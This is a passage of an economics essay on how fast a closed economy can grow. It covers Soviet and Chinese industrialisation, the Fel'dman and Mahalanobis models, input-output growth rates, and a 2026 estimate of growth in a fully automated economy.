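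To pay for the new factories, the state held down consumption. O'Rourke and Williamson's volume gives these shares of national income:

| | 1928 | 1937 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | 82% | 55% | 52% |
| Net investment | 10% | 23% | 15% |
| Defence | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Produced by farming | 48% | 31% | 30% |
| Produced by industry | 20% | 32% | 33% |

Millions of people also left the farms. Cheremukhin and colleagues put the farm share of the labour force at 74 percent in 1928 and 54 percent in 1940. *New Russian Economic History*, a survey of the field by Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich (2024), gives a much higher starting figure of 87 percent.

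The difference matters because it changes the estimate of how much more workers produced outside farming. Farming produced 48 percent of output, so if 87 percent of workers farmed, each worker elsewhere produced about seven times as much as a farmer. If 20 percent of the labour force left farming and went from the average output of a farmer to the average of other workers, total output would rise by 69 percent, or 4.5 percent a year over twelve years. If only 74 percent farmed, the same move would raise output by 27 percent, or 2 percent a year. The move out of farming could therefore explain anything from about half of the growth in income per head to nearly all of it.

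### The famine

These farmers were not surplus labour in Lewis's sense. Grain output fell significantly when the army drafted peasants in the First World War, even though the draft took far fewer people from the villages than later left under Stalin.

In 1929 Stalin began forcing peasants into collective farms so that the state could take their grain cheaply. State grain collections rose from about 10 million tons in 1928 to 30 million by the end of the 1930s. Many peasants slaughtered their animals rather than give them up, and the number of horses fell by more than half. In the famine of 1932–33, between 5 and 10.8 million people died. Zhuravskaya and colleagues use the midpoint, 7.9 million. Ukraine had the most deaths, and Kazakhstan lost the largest share of its population.

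The government kept exporting grain throughout. It sold about 5 million tonnes abroad in both 1930 and 1931, and more than 1.5 million in each of the two famine years. At 250 kilograms a person, 1.5 million tonnes would have fed 6 million people for a year.

Collectivisation worked poorly even as a way of paying for factories. The economist James Millar estimated that farming supplied at most a third of the capital the country built up during the first plan. One reason is that the state had to send tractors to the villages to replace horses that had died.

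### The machines came from abroad

In 1934 Rozengol'ts, the commissar for foreign trade, announced that the Soviet Union no longer depended on the capitalist world. "There is not a machine we cannot manufacture", he wrote in *Russia's Economic Growth* (1934). Because he had every reason to exaggerate that independence, his import figures are more credible where they show dependence.

Soviet workshops had installed 159,000 lathes since the revolution. About 100,000 of them, or 63 percent, were imported, 70,000 during the first five-year plan. That 63 percent is close to the import share of Korea's machine tools around 1980. Soviet spending on imported equipment passed 600 million roubles in 1931.

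Rozengol'ts compared almost 2 billion roubles of imported equipment with 50 billion invested in basic industry during the plan, which suggests an import share of only 4 percent. The true share was higher, because Soviet trade statistics are in gold roubles at world prices, while domestic investment was in ordinary roubles, which bought much less. These figures do not show how much higher it was.

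Tractors are a good example of what the imports did. The Soviet Union spent more than 225 million roubles on foreign tractors and about a third as much, 75 to 80 million, on foreign equipment for its own tractor plants. Once those plants were running, tractor imports fell from 80 million roubles in 1931 to 2.4 million in 1933.

Foreign firms also designed many of the plants. Sutton's *Western Technology and Soviet Economic Development* describes how two American firms built steel complexes, McKee at Magnitogorsk and Freyn at Kuznetsk. Buck Morss's *Dreamworlds of Mass Culture* (2015) quotes Sutton's estimate that between 1929 and 1932 the designs were American and probably half the equipment was German, much of it built to American drawings. Sutton concluded that Soviet technology from 1930 to 1945 was Western technology "converted to the metric system".

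That judgement is about where the plants came from and does not show how much less the country would have produced without them. *The Effect of Western Technology on Soviet Industrial Development* (Markevich and Santavirta, 2025) comes closer to an answer for one industry. In 1931–33 Soviet Karelia, on the Finnish border, recruited more than 5,000 Americans and Canadians of Finnish descent. The newcomers, many of them loggers, mechanics and drivers, brought tools and tractors and trained local workers. Markevich and Santavirta compared wood-processing enterprises where the newcomers settled with enterprises that had none, many of them in the neighbouring Northern Region.

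Output per worker had been flat in both groups in the 1920s. After the foreigners arrived, it rose about 60 percent more where they worked, and the gain lasted until at least 1938, by which time many of them had gone home or fallen victim to Stalin's purges. The gain was larger where local people had more schooling or spoke a language close to Finnish.

The result shows that foreign know-how could raise output a great deal within a few years, and that local workers could keep using it after their teachers had left. But the result does not apply directly to the whole country. Foreigners made up about 4 percent of Karelia's industrial workforce but never more than 0.2 percent of the Soviet Union's, and Markevich and Santavirta found no similar gain across Karelian industry as a whole.

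The Great Depression made all this cheaper because Western engineers needed work and machine builders had idle factories. By 1932 the Soviet Union was taking 70 percent of Germany's machine tool exports and 45 to 50 percent of the machinery exports of the nine largest exporting countries, up from 17 percent in 1928–29. Although it had become a large buyer, it could still get what it ordered because other customers had stopped buying.

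### Why the imports stopped

Soviet equipment imports fell from more than 600 million roubles in 1931 to 270 million in 1932 and about 60 million in 1933, according to the text of Rozengol'ts's article. The article's table gives 131 million for machinery in 1933, but the fall is steep on either figure. Total imports fell from 80 percent of their 1913 level in 1931 to 20 percent by the end of the decade.

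Dohan (1976), in *The Economic Origins of Soviet Autarky 1927/28-1934*, argues that the collapse of Soviet trade took planners by surprise. The older explanation is that Stalin had always planned it, and imported machines so that the country could later stop importing them. World grain prices roughly halved after 1929, while machinery prices fell much less. If grain fell by half and machines by a fifth, each machine would cost 60 percent more grain. Importing countries added to the problem by restricting Soviet goods, as France and Belgium did with special licences in 1930 and the United States did with temporary embargoes on timber, matches and other products.

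The Soviet Union had also paid for much of its machinery with short-term credit. It owed about 1 billion roubles at the end of 1931, and about 625 million fell due in 1933, more than it had spent on foreign equipment in its best year. Lenders were wary, and bills issued by the Soviet trading company in New York sold at a discount of as much as 27 percent.

Dohan's account is more convincing. Before 1931 many Soviet economists expected imports to keep rising, and most of the writings that present self-sufficiency as the original plan date from later. Even Rozengol'ts wrote that his government did not favour "autarchy" and might import more if it could get long-term loans at a normal rate of interest. The Soviet Union had run into the foreign-exchange gap in Chenery and Strout's model. Korea met the same limit in the 1960s and overcame it by exporting more, which was far easier in a growing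 world economy.

Most of the rise in Soviet national income came after the cut in imports, in a single spurt between 1934 and 1937. In those years, though, the plants built under the first plan began to produce in quantity and farming recovered from the famine. Output per industrial worker fell by more than a quarter during the first plan and returned to its earlier level by the end of the decade.

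Soviet factories had also become much better at building machines. Dohan cites an estimate that the real cost of producing machinery fell by about 68 percent between 1927/28 and 1932. A machine that cost three times the world price in 1927/28 would therefore have cost about the world price by 1932, if that price had not changed. This supports the earlier finding that the penalty for making machines at home shrinks with time, though Soviet builders learned from imported tools and foreign drawings.

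### The dispute over what Stalin's policies added

Russia's growth under Stalin might have happened anyway. National income per head had risen 3.3 percent a year from 1906 to 1913. War, revolution and civil war then cut it by more than 60 percent by 1921, and in 1928 it was still below its 1913 level. An economy that far below its former path can grow fast just by returning to it.

In a 2003 book, Robert Allen took a fairly favourable view of Soviet industrialisation. He thought tsarist Russia had little prospect of growing like Japan, because its boom had rested on railways and grain exports. In his account the Soviet state added most to growth by moving workers and capital from farms to factories.

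Cheremukhin and colleagues agree about that movement but disagree about its value. In their later paper, *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia*, they use a model with two sectors, farming and everything else, to look for frictions, meaning anything that keeps workers or capital where they produce less. The most important frictions under the tsars were monopolies and barriers to new firms, which kept industry small. Soviet planners removed them by ordering factories to expand, but productivity suffered in both sectors. According to Zhuravskaya and colleagues, it ended up 10 percent below the tsarist trend in farming and 7 percent below it in manufacturing. Overall, the economy did about as well as it would have on that trend, but with much lower consumption.

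This finding can be true even though the standard accounts show total factor productivity growing 1.7 percent a year from 1928 to 1940. When workers move from farms to factories, where they produce more, the country's productivity rises even if neither farms nor factories improve.

The answer also depends on what Stalin's economy is compared with. One alternative is the New Economic Policy, the mixed economy of state industry and private farming that Stalin abolished in 1928. If productivity under that policy had grown 0.5 percent a year, as under the tsars, Stalin's economy would have lagged at first but moved ahead by the end of the 1930s. With growth of 2 percent a year, as in Japan, Stalin's economy would have fallen far behind. Zhuravskaya and colleagues report that both Allen and Cheremukhin's group think the New Economic Policy, without collectivisation, would probably have done better.

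Sutton's claim is about the source of the technology and is compatible with either view. None of the three gives a figure for how much growth the Soviet Union lost by trading little after 1932. Estimating that would require knowing how it would have grown with the same government and open trade.

### Soviet growth after the war

The 1950s are in some ways a better test, because the Cold War had sharply reduced purchases of Western technology, and trade with the rest of the Communist bloc brought in mainly food and materials, with only some equipment. The figures below, from O'Rourke and Williamson's volume, are percentages a year.

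| | 1928–40 | 1950–60 | 1960–70 | 1970–75 | 1975–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| Capital | 9.0 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 6.8 |
| Labour | 3.3 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Total factor productivity | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

The Soviet capital stock grew 9.5 percent a year in the 1950s, almost as fast as Korea's, which grew 9.8 percent a year from 1963 to 1997. A country that made most of its own machines could therefore add machines about as fast as one that imported many of them. Soviet productivity growth of 1.6 percent was also close to Young's figure for Korea.

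Labour grew much faster in Korea than in the Soviet Union. In Young's figures for Korea outside farming, labour adjusted for schooling grew 6.4 percent a year, 5.2 points faster than Soviet labour. With labour's share of income at 0.6, matching the Korean rate would have added 3.1 points to Soviet output growth, enough to close most of the gap with Korea. This overstates labour's role, because the Korean figure leaves out the farms that many of the workers came from. Total Korean employment grew 2.8 percent a year, and by that measure labour explains only about 1 point of the gap.

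Soviet capital figures are also somewhat suspect. They rest on prices that planners set, and they count every factory at its cost, including those whose output no customer needed.

Soviet growth slowed from the 1960s, and economists still dispute why. The simplest explanation is that the supply of new workers ran out while investment continued. Martin Weitzman argued in 1970 that Soviet machines were poor substitutes for workers, so each extra machine added less output than the last. Critics replied that nobody had explained why Soviet machines should differ so much from machines elsewhere, and that a gradual decline in returns did not fit a sudden break in growth around 1970. They attributed more of the slowdown to planning, which worked less well as the economy grew more complicated. For example, ministries kept old factories open, although refitting one cost about 55 percent more than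 building a new one.

A lack of foreign machines does not explain the timing of the Soviet slowdown well. In the late 1970s, when oil exports were paying for more imports, foreign technology made up 10 to 30 percent of Soviet investment in equipment, yet growth was less than half its 1950s rate. The country also still had much to copy, since its industrial workers produced only about 30 percent as much as American ones in 1980.

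### China from 1949 to 1978

China's Communist government, which took power in 1949, followed the Soviet example. The Soviet Union agreed to supply and help build 156 large projects. China completed about 150 of them, including steel mills, power stations and the country's first car plant. Thousands of Soviet engineers came to run the work, and China paid for most of the equipment by exporting farm products and minerals.

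The official GDP index gives the following growth rates. As with the later figures, other estimates are lower.

| Period | Main events | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1952–57 | First five-year plan, with Soviet-aided plants | 9.2% |
| 1957–62 | Great Leap Forward, famine, Soviet withdrawal | −2.0% |
| 1962–65 | Recovery | 15.1% |
| 1965–78 | Third Front, Cultural Revolution, imported plants | 6.2% |
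| 1978–2010 | Market reforms and growing trade | 9.9% |

In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise within a few years. Officials merged farms into huge communes and sent millions of peasants to build dams or to smelt iron in small furnaces, and much of the iron was useless. Local leaders reported harvests that did not exist, and the state took grain based on those reports. It exported more than 4 million tonnes of grain in 1959 while people were starving. Estimates of the deaths range from about 15 million to 45 million, and many are close to 30 million.

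The Soviet Union called its experts home from China in the summer of 1960, after a political quarrel, and left many projects unfinished. China's output fell by almost a third between 1960 and 1962, according to official figures. The fall is very weak evidence of the value of Soviet help, because the famine had begun before the experts left. The rapid growth of the next three years was mostly recovery, and farming had gone back to more sensible methods in 1962–65.

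In 1964 the Chinese government, fearing an American or Soviet attack, began the Third Front, a programme to build factories deep inland. Planners put steelworks and arms plants in mountain valleys, far from their customers and suppliers, and had to build railways to reach them. By common estimates the programme took about 40 percent of national investment between 1965 and 1975. Much of that money would have produced more on the coast. China would have borne this cost of preparing for war even if it had traded freely.

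China began to open before Mao's death. In 1973 its leaders approved a plan to buy about $4.3 billion worth of complete industrial plants from Japan, Western Europe and the United States, including thirteen large fertiliser plants and a modern steel-rolling mill. Self-reliance had evidently left gaps that Chinese engineers could not fill quickly, even after fifteen years of heavy investment in industry.

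Dwight Perkins and Thomas Rawski compared the two periods in 2008, using lower output figures than the official index for the years before 1978.

| Growth per year | 1952–78 | 1978–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 4.4% | 9.5% |
| Capital | 5.8% | 9.6% |
| Labour, adjusted for schooling | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Total factor productivity | 0.5% | 3.8% |

Productivity accounts for 3.3 of the 5.1 percentage points by which growth rose, and faster investment for most of the rest. This fits Krugman's observation that Chinese efficiency looked much better measured from 1978 than from the 1960s. Some of the earliest gains came when farming families got their own plots and could sell part of the harvest. That needed no foreign buyers or foreign machines, so trade can't explain all of the improvement. Later gains came from private firms, freer prices and the spread of foreign methods, all at the same time.

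Cheremukhin and colleagues also compared Mao's policies after 1957 with Stalin's after 1928. According to Zhuravskaya and colleagues, Cheremukhin's group found that China moved workers off the land more slowly than the Soviet Union and did more harm to farm productivity, but improved its factories faster. The two countries did about equally well in income per head.

### The world as a whole

The world is the only economy with no other economy outside it. According to figures Ventura takes from Maddison, its income per head grew as follows:

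| Period | Growth in world income per head, per year |
|---|---|
| 1820–70 | 0.53% |
| 1870–1913 | 1.30% |
| 1913–50 | 0.91% |
| 1950–73 | 2.93% |
| 1973–98 | 1.33% |

In the best period, 1950 to 1973, the world's total output grew by a little under 5 percent a year, with population growth accounting for almost 2 points of that. Total growth was about half the East Asian rate, which at first sight suggests a low limit on how fast a closed economy can grow.

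The world's growth rate, however, is an average over countries in very different positions. The United States and a few others already used the best methods available and could grow only as fast as better ones were invented. In many poor countries, output per head was hardly growing. A country with 5 percent of world output that grows 9 percent a year adds only 0.45 percentage points to world growth. Even if half of world output had come from countries growing at 9 percent and half from rich countries growing at 4 percent, the total would have grown 6.5 percent.

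The supply of labour also limited growth. Suppose the world had the capital-output ratio and capital share of the sample economy, its workforce grew 2 percent a year, and its productivity grew another 2 percent. Labour and productivity would contribute 3.2 percentage points of growth. For output to grow 9 percent a year, capital would have to contribute the other 5.8 points, so the capital stock would have to grow 14.5 percent a year. Investment would have to take 49 percent of output in the first year and about 80 percent after ten years, because capital would keep growing faster than output. A world with a limited number of workers could not have sustained this, whether or not it had a trading partner.

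World growth since 1950 is therefore weak evidence about how being closed affects an economy's growth. The world as a whole has not yet grown at a catch-up rate, which is a reason for caution about any forecast that it will. But what held it back was a shortage of new methods and workers, and an AI-directed sector might supply both.

Maddison's figures give a better clue about trade inside a closed economy. World growth was slow between 1913 and 1950, when wars and tariffs broke up trade between countries, and fastest between 1950 and 1973, when that trade revived. Ventura found that, across regions and periods, when trade grew 1 percentage point faster, income per head tended to grow about 0.3 points faster. Ventura warns that this does not show which caused which, and the wars did damage in many other ways. The world economy of 1950 to 1973 was closed, but it was not isolated in the way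 the Soviet Union was.

### How much of the shortfall comes from closure

The Soviet Union and China grew more slowly than Korea for many reasons besides a lack of trade. Their governments killed or imprisoned millions of people, including engineers and managers. Planners directed factories without knowing what customers needed, and a plant that wasted materials could not go bankrupt.

Preparing for war also drew resources away from investment. Between 1937 and 1940 the Soviet defence share rose by 10 points of national income while net investment fell by 8. In an economy with a capital-output ratio of 2.5, that fall lowers capital growth by 3.2 points and output growth by about 1.3 points. The sample economy would lose as much output growth if it could not import machinery and had no time to develop substitutes.

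In a broader estimate in 1995, William Easterly and Stanley Fischer compared Soviet growth with that of other countries between 1960 and 1989, allowing for initial income and for growth in labour and capital. The Soviet economy grew 2.28 percentage points a year more slowly than the comparison implied.

That figure covers planning, military priorities and isolation together. Closure alone probably did less damage, unless the rest of the Soviet system was helping growth. Lee's estimates imply a productivity loss of about 1 point a year from doing without imported machines, which would leave 1.3 points for the Soviet economy's other problems. A loss much larger than 1 point would leave implausibly little for them. But Easterly and Fischer's comparison takes the growth of capital as given, so it leaves out any growth lost because home-made machines were expensive and the Soviet Union built fewer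 of them.

Neither country was fully closed when it grew fastest. Apart from the recovery after the famine, China grew fastest when it was building plants with Soviet aid. The rapid Soviet growth of 1934–37 came after imports fell, but it relied on factories that Americans had designed and Germans had partly equipped. An economy that started without foreign machines or designs might have done worse than either country, but a world-scale expansion would not have that handicap.

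## Calculating how fast an economy can grow by making its own machines

No closed economy has yet had both good methods and plenty of workers, but we can calculate an upper limit on how fast such an economy could grow. A factory that takes three years to make as many machines as it contains can expand by at most a third a year, however much its owners want to invest.

### Fel'dman's model

Grigorii Fel'dman, an economist at the Soviet planning agency Gosplan, built a growth model on this idea in *National Income and Its Growth* (1928). His closed economy has two sectors, one making machines and the other making consumer goods. A new machine can go to either sector but must then stay there, since a loom, for example, can't be used to build a rolling mill. The model assumes an unlimited supply of workers. It became widely known only after Domar restated it in *A Soviet model of growth* (1957).

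Suppose that each sector needs 3 units of capital for every unit it produces in a year. Machine makers have 90 units of capital, so they make 30 machines a year, counting each machine as one unit. Consumer-goods makers have 210 and produce 70. If machine makers keep 30 percent of the new machines, or 9, their capital grows from 90 to 99 and their output grows 10 percent. If they keep 90 percent, or 27, their output grows 30 percent. In symbols, machine output grows at the rate

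g = γ/v,

where γ is the share of new machines that returns to machine making and v is the capital needed per unit of yearly machine output. Consumer-goods output eventually grows at the same rate, because its new machines come from the same factories. If 5 percent of machines wear out each year, the two growth rates drop to 5 and 25 percent.

The next table shows the output of consumer goods for three values of γ, ignoring wear.

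| Year | 30% returned | 60% returned | 90% returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 5 | 113 | 100 | 79 |
| 10 | 182 | 174 | 113 |
| 15 | 292 | 358 | 237 |
| 20 | 471 | 817 | 700 |

Consumption never falls, but with 90 percent returned it stays below the 30 percent path until year 17. By then people have consumed 755 units less than on the 30 percent path, almost eleven years of consumption at the starting level, and they do not make up the shortfall until year 21. With 60 percent returned, consumption passes the 30 percent path in year 12 and is higher than on the 90 percent path until year 23.

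Fel'dman ranked a larger machine-making sector third among the ways to speed up growth, after fuller use of the capital in each sector. For example, adding a second shift raises output without a new factory. Ellman (2018), in *Fel'dman, Grigorii Alexandrovich*, notes that Fel'dman is nonetheless known as the father of the "heavy industry first" strategy.

A country that wants to grow faster also needs time to enlarge its machine-making sector. Erlich (1967), in *Development Strategy and Planning*, considered an economy that invests 15 percent of its income and grows 5 percent a year, again with a v of 3. To double its growth rate, it has to double the share of its capital in machine making. This takes four years even if every additional machine goes to that sector, or about two if consumer-goods makers also stop replacing worn-out equipment.

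The model overstates how hard this shift is, because much of an economy's capital can be put to a different use without being moved. Weitzman (1971) pointed out in *Shiftable Versus Non-Shiftable Capital* that railways can carry building materials as easily as flour, and that a power station can supply either sector.

### Mahalanobis and India's second plan

The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis developed the same model independently, and India's second five-year plan, for 1956–61, followed it. According to Katano (1964), in *Book Reviews*, Mahalanobis's version assigned a third of investment to industries that make capital goods.

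In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Mahalanobis used fertilizer to explain the idea. India could spend a one-time sum of less than 100 million dollars in foreign exchange on a plant to make machinery for fertilizer factories. The plant would take five or six years to build, and the first fertilizer factory would take about five more. After that, India could set up a new factory every year without importing the machinery.

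The American economist Robert Dorfman objected that this route would delay the fertilizer by ten or twelve years. India would have to import fertilizer, and perhaps grain, in the meantime, and Dorfman wanted to count those imports as a cost of the plan. Mahalanobis replied that India was already importing food for hungry people and could not wait indefinitely for a perfect plan. He also acknowledged that the policy might not suit a small country.

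Foreign exchange ran short almost at once. India's reserves of gold and foreign currency fell from 1,866 million dollars at the end of 1955 to 722 million three years later, according to *An Overview* (Bhagwati and Srinivasan, 1975). In its *Report of the Central Board of Directors* (1957), the Reserve Bank of India blamed record imports, both of food and of goods for development projects, and thought that planners had underestimated what the plan would need from abroad. Early in 1957 the government stopped new projects from taking on foreign-exchange commitments.

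Food prices rose too. The grain harvest fell by 1.6 million tons in 1955–56, and wholesale prices rose 13.8 percent that year. They rose another 8.3 percent the next year despite a better harvest, because investment had raised incomes and people bought more food.

Many of the new factories were also inefficient. Bhagwati and Srinivasan write that firms needed a licence to expand, even to add one machine that would balance a production line. The government automatically protected domestic producers from imports, so a badly run plant could survive.

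The foreign-exchange crisis is weak evidence against the model, which describes an economy that already makes its own machines. India was trying to become one and had to import its first machine-building plants. The food shortage is a better objection, because the model leaves out the food workers need, and the people who built India's steelworks spent their wages on grain. Katano reports similar criticism from the economists Shigeto Tsuru and Amartya Sen, who said that Mahalanobis had left out demand. Inefficient plants also raise v, which the model takes as given. If v rises from 3 to 5 and a third of new machines go back into machine-building, growth falls from 11.1 percent to 6.7 percent.

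India's slow growth in the early years does not contradict the model. If investment is equally productive in both sectors, Mahalanobis's equation for national income after t years becomes

Y(t)/Y(0) = 1 + (a/γ) × [(1 + γ/v)^t − 1],

where a is the share of income that the country invests at the start. India saved about 9 percent of its income in 1955–56. With a = 0.09, γ = 1/3 and v = 3, income grows 4.0 percent a year over nine years. India's income actually grew 4.3 percent a year between 1955–56 and 1964–65. The close match is partly luck, since 3 is only a round figure for v, but it shows how little even a sound plan could achieve from such low investment.

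The model also predicts that growth will accelerate, but India's did not. Output of capital goods grew almost 20 percent a year from 1960 to 1965, four times as fast as output of consumer goods. Capital goods output then fell, and in 1970 it was still 8 percent below its 1965 level. Drought had cut incomes, foreign aid had shrunk and industrial investment was weak. More machine-building capacity does not raise growth if too few firms order machines.

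### From two sectors to many industries

A single figure for v leaves out a long supply chain, because machine builders need steel, steelworks need ore and power, and both need machines. An input-output table records these links. Each row shows where one industry's output goes, and each column shows what one industry buys. *Foundations of Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth* (Spulber, 1964) includes an early table of this kind that Soviet statisticians drew up for 1923/24. Wassily Leontief, who later made the method standard, reviewed the table.

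Calculating growth requires both a table of purchases and the stock of equipment needed for each unit of yearly output. The stock is counted separately because a steelworks uses up ore every day but keeps its furnaces for decades. The following example economy has two industries and reinvests everything. To keep the arithmetic short, only machines count as capital, and they never wear out.

| | Steelworks | Machine works |
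|---|---|---|
| Output per year | 125 tonnes | 100 machines |
| Steel used per year | 25 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| Machines in place | 200 | 200 |

Making a tonne of steel uses 0.2 tonnes of steel and takes 1.6 machines in place. Making a machine uses one tonne of steel and takes 2 machines in place. If x is steel output, y is machine output and g is the growth rate, then

x = 0.2x + y and y = g × (1.6x + 2y).

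The first equation gives x = 1.25y. Putting this into the second gives y = g × 4y, so g is 1/4, or 25 percent. The economy has 400 machines and makes 100 more each year. If it sends half of the new machines to each industry, it produces 25 percent more of both goods next year.

This is the economy's self-reproduction growth rate, also called the von Neumann growth rate after the mathematician John von Neumann. The machine works alone could grow 50 percent a year, because its 200 machines make 100 more each year, but it would run out of steel. Including the steelworks raises v from 2 to 4.

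For many industries, the same calculation is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Here x lists the output of every industry, A is the inputs used up per unit of output, D is the replacement of worn-out capital, and B is the capital in place per unit of output. A computer finds the rate at which all industries can grow together. Binder, for example, uses an American table with 398 industries.

### The turnpike theorem

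The fastest-growing mix of industries matters even though few economies start with it and nobody wants only steel and machine tools in the end. The turnpike theorem, which Dorfman set out with Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow in 1958, explains why. Over a long horizon, the best path moves towards that mix, stays close to it for most of the time, and turns towards the desired goods only near the end. A driver on a long journey similarly goes out of the way to use a motorway, whatever the destination.

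Suppose, for example, that the planners of Fel'dman's economy care only about the output of consumer goods in year 20. Their best plan is to put every new machine into machine making for 16 years, then send every new machine to consumer-goods makers for four. Output of consumer goods stays at 70 for the first 16 years and reaches about 4,060 in year 20, compared with 471 if they put 30 percent of new machines into machine making throughout. The first 16 years would be the same if they wanted warships instead. If the target year were four years away or less, making more machine-making machines first would gain them nothing.

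People also care about consumption along the way. Weitzman describes the two-sector model's best path in that case. Planners first put all investment into whichever sector is too small, then let both grow at the same rate. That rate is below the self-reproduction growth rate because some new machines always go to consumer-goods makers.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes free labour, unlimited land and ore, machines that start work the year after a firm makes them, and methods that never improve. The table shows the effect of changing each assumption in the two-industry economy, where the calculated growth rate is 25 percent.

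| Left out | Calculated rate is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Too high | 3% in the long run, if people run the machines and their number grows 3% a year |
| Land | Too high | No change until good sites run out, then slower growth |
| Poorer ores | Too high | 17%, if steel needs twice as much machinery per tonne |
| Building time | Too high | 21%, if new machines start work a year later |
| Learning | Too low | 31%, if both industries come to need a fifth less machinery |

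Labour matters most, because diminishing returns pull the economy's growth rate down towards that of the workforce. If robots do the work, the input-output table includes robot production as another industry, and the cost of the robots lowers the calculated growth rate.

The effect of poorer ores depends on the metal. Miners must process twice as much rock per tonne of metal when the grade halves. Binder reports that the average grade of mined copper ore has fallen from about 2 percent in 1900 to 0.5 percent today, while the best iron ores are only about twice as rich as the worst. Manufacturers can also replace some copper with aluminium. A fixed table rules out such substitutions, which is another reason the calculated rate may be too low.

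As with mines, longer building times slow growth more in a faster-growing economy. In Erlich's example, lengthening building time from one year to three cuts growth from 5 percent to 4.8 percent. If builders spread their spending evenly over the three years, the same change cuts growth from 30 percent to about 24 percent.

Using machines more fully, by contrast, raises the growth rate, as Fel'dman saw. An economy that runs its machines for one shift a day could nearly double its growth rate by running them for two, if it had enough workers and the machines did not wear out much faster.

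Some of these errors offset one another. If poorer ore, a one-year delay and a fifth less machinery are assumed together, the two-industry economy grows about 18 percent a year. That is well below 25 percent but still twice the East Asian rate, so the result depends mainly on whether the economy can do without human workers.

### How trade lets an economy skip an industry

In the two-industry economy, the steelworks and the machine works each have 200 machines. At 25 percent growth, a tonne of steel is worth half a machine. At that price, the steelworks sells its 100 spare tonnes for 50 machines, a 25 percent return on its 200 machines. The machine works earns the same return, since it has 50 machines left after buying steel.

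Now suppose a small economy with the same methods can buy steel abroad for 0.3 of a machine per tonne. It can put all its capital into machine works. With 400 machines it makes 200 a year and needs 200 tonnes of steel, for which it exports 60 machines. It keeps 140, so it grows 35 percent a year instead of 25. It also doesn't have to wait while it builds steelworks. If foreigners paid more than half a machine for a tonne, it would do better to make only steel and import its machines.

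The gain depends on foreigners who already have steelworks and will sell at that price. For the world as a whole, those steelworks and their machines are part of the expanding economy, so the limit is 25 percent again. Erlich noted that for a single country, access to trade weakens the case for building a large machine industry at home, and falling export prices strengthen it.

Spare capacity can take the place of a foreign supplier for a while. If half the steelworks in a closed economy stood idle, all new machines could go to the machine works, which would grow 50 percent a year. After about twenty months, the machine works would need all the steel the existing steelworks could make, and growth would then depend on building more steelworks.

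## Applying the calculation to a fully automated economy

The 25 percent growth of the two-industry economy came from invented numbers. In 2026 Binder did the same kind of calculation with US government data for 2017, using an input-output table of 398 industries and estimates of their buildings and equipment. Binder assumed that the economy has no imports or exports, reinvests all its output and keeps the production methods of 2017, except that robots and AI do all the work.

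If robots and AI cost nothing and plants ran the hours they run now, this economy's self-reproduction growth rate would be 0.61 a year, compounded continuously. Output would double in 0.693/0.61 = 1.14 years, or about 14 months, and rise 84 percent in a year. East Asian growth of 9 to 10 percent a year is a continuously compounded rate of about 0.09.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* then removes the simplifications one at a time. It also considers running plants for longer hours, using a Census Bureau survey of how much manufacturers could produce in an emergency. In that case, plants run day and night except for maintenance.

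| Allowing also for | Rate at present hours | Doubling time | Rate at emergency hours | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (free labour) | 0.61 | 14 months | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 15 months | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 16 months | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Building delays | 0.45 | 18 months | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 36 months | 0.32 | 26 months |

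At emergency hours, then, output grows about 80 percent a year before consumption and 38 percent after it.

### The cost of robots and computing

In Binder's central case, a robot body costs $30,000, works nearly all the hours in a year and replaces about four manual workers. Replacing any worker, manual or not, also requires computing. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 workers. The figure of 130 assumes that matching a human brain takes a million billion operations a second.

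These robots are far cheaper than the ones that raised the sample economy's capital-output ratio from 2.5 to 5. At Binder's prices, robots and servers worth at most 9 would replace the sample economy's workers, who earn a total of 60 a year, and the ratio would rise only to 2.6.

If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the rate at emergency hours falls from 0.79 to 0.46. The error could be larger, because the plausible range for the brain's computing needs spans four orders of magnitude. Commenting as djbinder, Binder accepted that growth could be much slower if computing cost a thousand times more. He expected the problem to be temporary, because the cost of running AI keeps falling.

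### Ore, oil and electricity

To allow for poorer deposits, the study doubles the capital that mines and wells need per unit of output. Oil and gas account for roughly 60 percent of the resulting loss. Doubling the capital needs of only the copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines lowers the rate from 0.788 to 0.786.

Copper could become a bigger problem after several doublings. Most of the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock of buildings and machines means mining about as much copper as has been mined so far. That would lower the grade of newly mined ore from about 0.5 to 0.37 percent, and mines would need 1.4 times as much capital per tonne of copper. In an economy ten times today's size, the grade would be about 0.15 percent. Below roughly 0.1 percent, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains, and extracting it may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

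Oil would run short much sooner. People have already used about half of the recoverable total. Building a second capital stock as large as today's would take 700 to 1,000 billion of the remaining 1,500 billion barrels, and a fivefold expansion would need more oil than remains. Gas and coal could last for several doublings, but burning that much coal would be disastrous for the climate.

The doubled mining costs in the table are also supposed to cover a switch to other energy sources, but *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives separate results for that switch, and they are much lower than 0.70. With projected 2030 costs, the rate is 0.50 if nuclear plants supply all electricity and 0.45 if solar panels with four hours of battery storage do. A reader objected that four hours is not nearly enough, and Binder agreed in the paper's comments.

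The headline rates therefore apply to an economy that keeps burning gas and coal. With roughly the same delays and saving, the solar case grows at a rate of about 0.40 a year before consumption and 0.20 after it, so the economy doubles every three and a half years.

### Building time and consumption

At a continuous growth rate of 0.59 a year, the economy grows 34 percent in half a year. A factory that stands unfinished for that long therefore burdens the economy as much as one that costs 34 percent more and starts work at once. The study assumes an average delay of one month before equipment starts work and six months before buildings do.

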